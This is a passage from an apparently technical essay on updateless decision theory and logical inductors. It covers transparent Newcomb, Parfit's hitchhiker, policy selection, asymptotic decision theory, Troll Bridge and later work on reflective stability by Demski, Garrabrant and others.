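| 98 (correct prediction) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 (full regardless) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 1 (empty regardless) | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent that leaves the money now wastes $1,000 in one round, so strictly speaking the case is mixed-upside, though very lopsided. Of the 99 full boxes this agent sees, 98 are full because of how it would choose, and it can't tell which one is the exception. Other kinds of error can leave it further behind in a single round. If the predictor reversed her forecast once in 100 rounds, this agent would get $1,000 in that round while the other got $1,001,000, but the averages would be the same as before.

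If the driver is equally fallible, about one in 99 rescued payers would have got the lift regardless of whether they would pay, so that hitchhiker gains nothing by paying the $1,000. But every hitchhiker in town was once in the desert and, while there, wanted to be the sort of agent that pays.

A reader of Schwarz's post objected that if the predictor never errs, no two-boxer ever sees a full box, so the situation in which two-boxers do better can't occur. Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind. This is a fair answer, and it means his comparison between agents facing the same full box depends on the predictor's rare mistakes.

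Garrabrant's problem is mixed-upside even with a perfect predictor. At b = 0, the agent gives up 5 for a reward it knows it won't get. His example therefore requires more of an agent than either of our two problems, and someone could accept that the hitchhiker should pay and still take the 10.

One commenter under Demski's post rejected any such compromise, arguing that reflective stability requires full updatelessness because an agent offered the chance today to become an agent that pays in tomorrow's counterfactual mugging should accept. That is right for a coin flip with known odds, but Demski doubts that it applies to facts the agent could calculate. If Omega's bet is on whether some large number is prime, the agent has to judge it by beliefs it held before it knew the answer, and those beliefs depend on how many of the usual rules of thumb about primes it had already applied.

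## Can a logical inductor be made updateless?

In ordinary probability theory, an updateless agent's prior beliefs already cover everything it might observe, and its reasoning never improves. A logical inductor gets better at reasoning over time, and its earliest prices can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues say that judgments based on those prices would be basically arbitrary. If the agent waits, the prices improve, but by then the inductor may have learned the facts that the agent was supposed to set aside.

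### Looking for a prior

Garrabrant tried to get a better prior from a universal inductor, which is a logical inductor with an empty deductive process whose prices form a probability distribution at every stage. Conditioning it on the theorems of a theory turns it into a logical inductor for that theory. One part of his agent worked out logical facts. The other used the universal inductor to choose a policy for responding to whatever facts the first part found, treating them as observations.

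This failed because a universal inductor is uncertain about which theory it is in, but not about the results of computations. A short program can produce the digits of π. A string that matches π for a million digits and then differs needs a longer program, so the inductor gives it much less probability. After seeing enough early digits, a universal inductor that has run for long enough is confident of the later ones, even without the axioms of arithmetic. It therefore can't stay uncertain about a distant digit, as a bet on that digit requires.

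*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a write-up of a discussion with Demski, works through such a bet. If a distant binary digit of π is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If the digit is 1, Omega gives the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been 0. When the digit is 1, the agent is confident that it is 1, so it adopts a policy of paying at 0, which it never expects to carry out, and collects $2. When the digit is 0, the agent refuses to pay.

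But to check that policy, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if π were different. The inductor's traders calculate π in many ways, some of them disguised, and Omega can't consistently change all the results without changing the rest of mathematics. If it changes only the calculations it recognises, the reward depends on how the inductor happens to calculate π. The write-up calls this unfair and recommends that an agent update on everything the predictor will hold fixed.

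Transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker don't raise this difficulty. Their predictors ask what a program would output given a certain input, and that question has an answer even if the program never receives the input.

Garrabrant gives a more general reason why logical updatelessness is hard in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017). In the simple models where updatelessness works, the agent chooses a table of responses at the beginning of time, and its later selves just look up what to do. An agent that learns mathematics can't write such a table, because its later selves will know things that it can't yet represent. It has to choose a program instead, which means handing control to a more powerful agent that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant compares this to a person trying to direct a powerful AI.

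### Conditioning on a policy

Even without logical uncertainty, it isn't obvious how to evaluate a policy. *The Happy Dance Problem* (Demski, 2017), based mainly on Garrabrant's ideas, gives the example of an agent that has a 50% chance of receiving $1,000. If it gets the money, it can do a happy dance, which is embarrassing enough to cost it $100. There is no predictor, so it shouldn't dance. But it expects to dance if it gets the money, assigning 40% probability to getting the money and dancing and 10% to getting the money and not dancing.

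An obvious way to represent the policy of dancing is the sentence "either there is no money or I dance". Conditioning on it rules out only the case where there is money and the agent doesn't dance, which had a probability of 10%. The chance of getting the money and dancing rises to 44.4%, and the expected payoff is $400. The policy of not dancing becomes "either there is no money or I don't dance". Conditioning on that rules out the 40% case where there is money and the agent dances, which leaves a 16.7% chance of $1,000, or an expected $166.66. The agent concludes that it should dance, because refusing would make the money less likely.

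An earlier proposal avoided this by leaving the chance of the money at 50% and changing only the probability of dancing once it arrives. It correctly values dancing at $450 and not dancing at $500. But in transparent Newcomb, the policy of leaving the $1,000 should make a full box more likely, and this method can't raise that probability.

Demski's solution is to add facts about what the agent's program would do if it saw the money, including in worlds where no money appears. He calls these observation counterfactuals. The table shows how they can distinguish two situations in which the agent starts with identical beliefs about the money and the dance. In the second, someone usually pays only agents she expects to dance.

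| | No predictor | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Money, and the program dances | 40% | 40% |
| Money, and the program doesn't dance | 10% | 10% |
| No money, but the program would have danced | 40% | 0% |
| No money, and the program wouldn't have danced | 10% | 50% |
| Expected payoff if the program dances on seeing money | $450 | $900 |
| Expected payoff if it doesn't | $500 | $167 |

The agent still needs the probabilities in the third and fourth rows, and Demski admits that their origin is almost as mysterious as before. Dai commented that his original theory already used statements about what the agent's program outputs on a given input. He had guessed that a good theory of logical uncertainty would find the correlation by itself, because part of the predictor's computation analyses the agent's program. He asked whether anyone could now tell if logical induction does this.

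### Asymptotic decision theory

One way to supply the correlation is to give the agent explicit models of its environment. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) describes such a theory, ADT, in which each model is a function that takes an agent's behavior and returns a payoff. In a model of Newcomb's problem, for example, the behavior affects both the prediction and the choice of boxes.

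ADT first applies a "reality filter", which runs each model on ADT's own behavior and discards those whose expected payoff doesn't match the actual payoff. For each remaining model, it uses the logical inductor to estimate how well an agent optimized for that model would do in it. It picks the model with the highest estimate and acts as that optimized agent would. If the payoff is lower than expected, the model is less likely to pass the filter next time. ADT doesn't need to explore, because it can feed an action into a model without taking it.

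ADT does well in Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can calculate her forecast. LIDT ends up taking both boxes because the predictor can't foresee its exploration. With the correct model, ADT can work out that an agent that always takes one box gets the million, so it also takes one box. The write-up gives a 90% probability that ADT wins Parfit's hitchhiker for the same reason, but ADT does not pay in counterfactual mugging, presumably because the reality filter favours models in which the coin landed as it really did.

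The hitchhiker result depends on which models are on the list. Suppose one model assumes that the driver forecasts the program that is actually running, and that only the payment in town is open to choice. Its predictions of what ADT itself receives are always correct, so it passes the filter. If ADT reliably pays, this model estimates $1,000,000 for refusing, which beats the correct model's estimate of $999,000 for paying. ADT would start refusing, the driver would trust it less, and the correct model's estimate would then be the higher one again. If the chance of a lift equals the chance that the driver gives to payment, the two estimates are equal when ADT pays 99.9% of the time, and ADT would lose only about $1,000 a round. The write-up describes a similar standoff between two models in the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

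ADT also works only with a finite list of models. With an infinite list, it might keep pressing a button that gives electric shocks, because there would always be another model in which the shocks stop next time. An earlier theorem that ADT's optimiser does at least as well as every strategy on its list turned out to be false. In one counterexample, a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes she expects the optimiser not to take, and the optimiser also values one of the boxes itself at $10. The optimiser earns about $5 a round, though either box, taken every time, would have earned about $500. The write-up leaves open whether a weaker guarantee holds when such problems are excluded.

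### Letting an early stage choose

Demski's proposal in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* needs no list of models. It uses the same logical inductor at two stages, an early stage f(n) and the later stage n. The rule is:

**At stage f(n), choose the policy π that maximises E_f(n)[U_n | the agent uses π]. At stage n, take the action that π gives for the prices P_n.**

A policy here is a program that reads the later prices. In transparent Newcomb, it might be "if the price of 'the large box is full' is above 50 cents, leave the $1,000; otherwise take both". The agent learns everything it would have learned under LIDT, but it has already decided, at the early stage, how to use that knowledge. It occasionally tries out policies at random to get evidence about all of them. A predictor who can follow the calculation at stage f(n) sees which policy the agent has picked, even on these trial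 rounds, and responds to that policy.

Policy selection succeeds in transparent Newcomb if stage f(n) comes after the inductor has learned how the predictor behaves but before it learns what is in this round's box. It then compares an average of $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 with $11,000 for taking both boxes, and leaves the $1,000. If "the large box is full" is already in the deductive state at stage f(n), policy selection makes the same comparison as LIDT and also takes both boxes.

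Choosing a policy at an early stage f(n), before the agent sees the box, isn't always enough. If the early stage is powerful enough to simulate the predictor, it can work out that the box is full without looking. In Agent Simulates Predictor, f(n) therefore has to be small enough that the predictor can simulate the early stage but not vice versa. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will one-box, policy selection may choose to one-box just over 95% of the time.

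Demski's Planting Flowers problem is close to Parfit's hitchhiker, which he doesn't discuss in that post. Someone builds an agent to plant flowers and gives it goals of its own. She inspects the code and runs it only if she can predict that it will plant flowers. Planting them sets back the agent's own goals, but less than never existing would. An agent that uses policy selection plants the flowers if the early stage is still uncertain whether the creator ran the program. If the deductive state includes sense data or axioms from which the agent can infer that it exists, the early stage no longer has that uncertainty, and policy selection can't easily solve the problem.

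The hitchhiker can choose its policy in the desert, before it knows whether it will be rescued. The flower planter never has such a chance during its life, so it has to reason from a stage of the inductor at which its existence is still uncertain.

An agent using policy selection can also pay in counterfactual mugging when the coin is a mathematical fact, if the fact is too hard for stage f(n) to calculate. If f grows more slowly, this also works for easier facts, but the agent takes longer to reach sensible policies and has to take stranger possibilities seriously. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing f. One reader suggested using an even earlier stage, f(f(n)), to choose how to use stage f(n), but that stage's beliefs would be even worse.

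### Troll Bridge

Choosing a better f doesn't help with Troll Bridge. In this problem, an agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows it up exactly when the agent crosses because of its exploration rule. An agent that starts out thinking the bridge is dangerous will cross only when exploring, so it will see the bridge explode every time it crosses. Demski credits his ideas about this problem mainly to Sam Eisenstat, a MIRI researcher.

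Demski sketches a proof that a more optimistic agent also eventually refuses to cross. It uses Löb's theorem, which holds that if a formal system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then the system proves P. Let P be "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". Suppose P is provable and the early stage has had time to find the proof. The early stage then expects crossing to be worse than staying put, so the agent crosses only when it explores, in which case the troll blows up the bridge. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. From then on it stays off the bridge except when exploring, although it could have crossed safely. A slower f delays this, but the early stage eventually finds the proof as long as f(n) keeps growing.

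The troll example shows that an early stage can be misled by a valid proof about its own behavior as well as by immature prices, although neither of our two problems contains a troll.

### Several updateless agents

By 2019, Demski doubted whether updatelessness was the right goal, as well as the method for achieving it. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he argued that updatelessness works badly when several agents use it against one another. An updateless agent does well in chicken against an updateful one, because it can commit to driving straight and the other will swerve. If both are updateless, each tries to settle its policy before learning the other's, in what he called "a race to make the most uninformed decision". He thought agents usually learn to coordinate through experience with one another, which requires updating. He still thought it wise to be updateless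 about empirical facts, but he was uncomfortable treating logical facts so differently, and he suggested building agents that learn when to behave updatelessly.

The driver and the woman with the boxes respond to their forecasts of what the agent will do rather than racing it in this way, and the agent gains by being predictable. So Demski's argument counts against updatelessness as a general solution, but does not weaken the case for paying the driver.

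Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the subject, argued in 2024 that the difficulty comes from a basic trade-off. Letting your actions depend on a fact helps you respond to it, but others may exploit that dependence, or you may lose the benefits of a commitment. You have to decide which facts to use before you know them, and no rule gets this right for every set of starting beliefs. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, since it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the past self may have wanted the wrong response.

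A reader proposed a compromise in which the agent updates on computations but not on observations. This would handle the hitchhiker and most versions of transparent Newcomb, and the agent would never do worse because it thought clearly. It would fail when the agent can simulate the predictor, because then the contents of the box are also the result of a computation. Soto's own objections were that the distinction between computations and observations is blurry and that other agents might not respect it.

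### Work since 2025

The theorems about UDT's reflective stability in *Understanding Trust* don't yet cover logical inductors. The strongest theorem is about the version of UDT that chooses one action at a time. To prove it, Demski and colleagues assume that each modification changes the agent's response to only one observation. They also assume that the agent's estimate for "whichever action I end up judging best" is at least as high as its estimate for any particular action. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

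Applying UDT to a logical inductor requires a list of possible observations. An agent that thinks for longer changes its beliefs without seeing anything new, so the three authors treat its entire list of prices as the observation. But a sentence that states all of today's prices is too long for the inductor to have priced. Eisenstat's proposed solution, Bayesian logical induction, adds prices for these very long sentences, so that today's price of any ordinary sentence is the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by their probability. Each day's change then counts as an ordinary update on an observation. However, an inductor that gave probability 1 to its prices never changing would also meet Eisenstat's conditions, so the three authors think more conditions are needed. They only conjecture that some such set of conditions would give a good updateless theory.

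Demski's notes from October 2025 describe an attempt, prompted by Garrabrant, to improve the theorems by letting instances of a UDT agent communicate. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong reference entry he edited in May 2026, says that UDT "in some senses, does not learn". The entry describes a compromise in which the agent may revise some of its prior probabilities without fully updating on what it sees.

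An unsigned manuscript from about the same time, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the assumptions of the 2025 theorem. It allows the agent to be wrong about the value of its best action, which the theorem requires it to know, as long as the error shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns. The agent's preference for modifying itself then also vanishes on average. One version of the result requires the agent to keep trying every combination of responses to a pair of observations, and assumes each combination has a fixed long-run average payoff.

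That assumption excludes some of the predictors that make LIDT fail. If the predictor knows the agent's usual behavior but can't foresee when it will explore, the payoff of leaving the $1,000 depends on that usual behavior.
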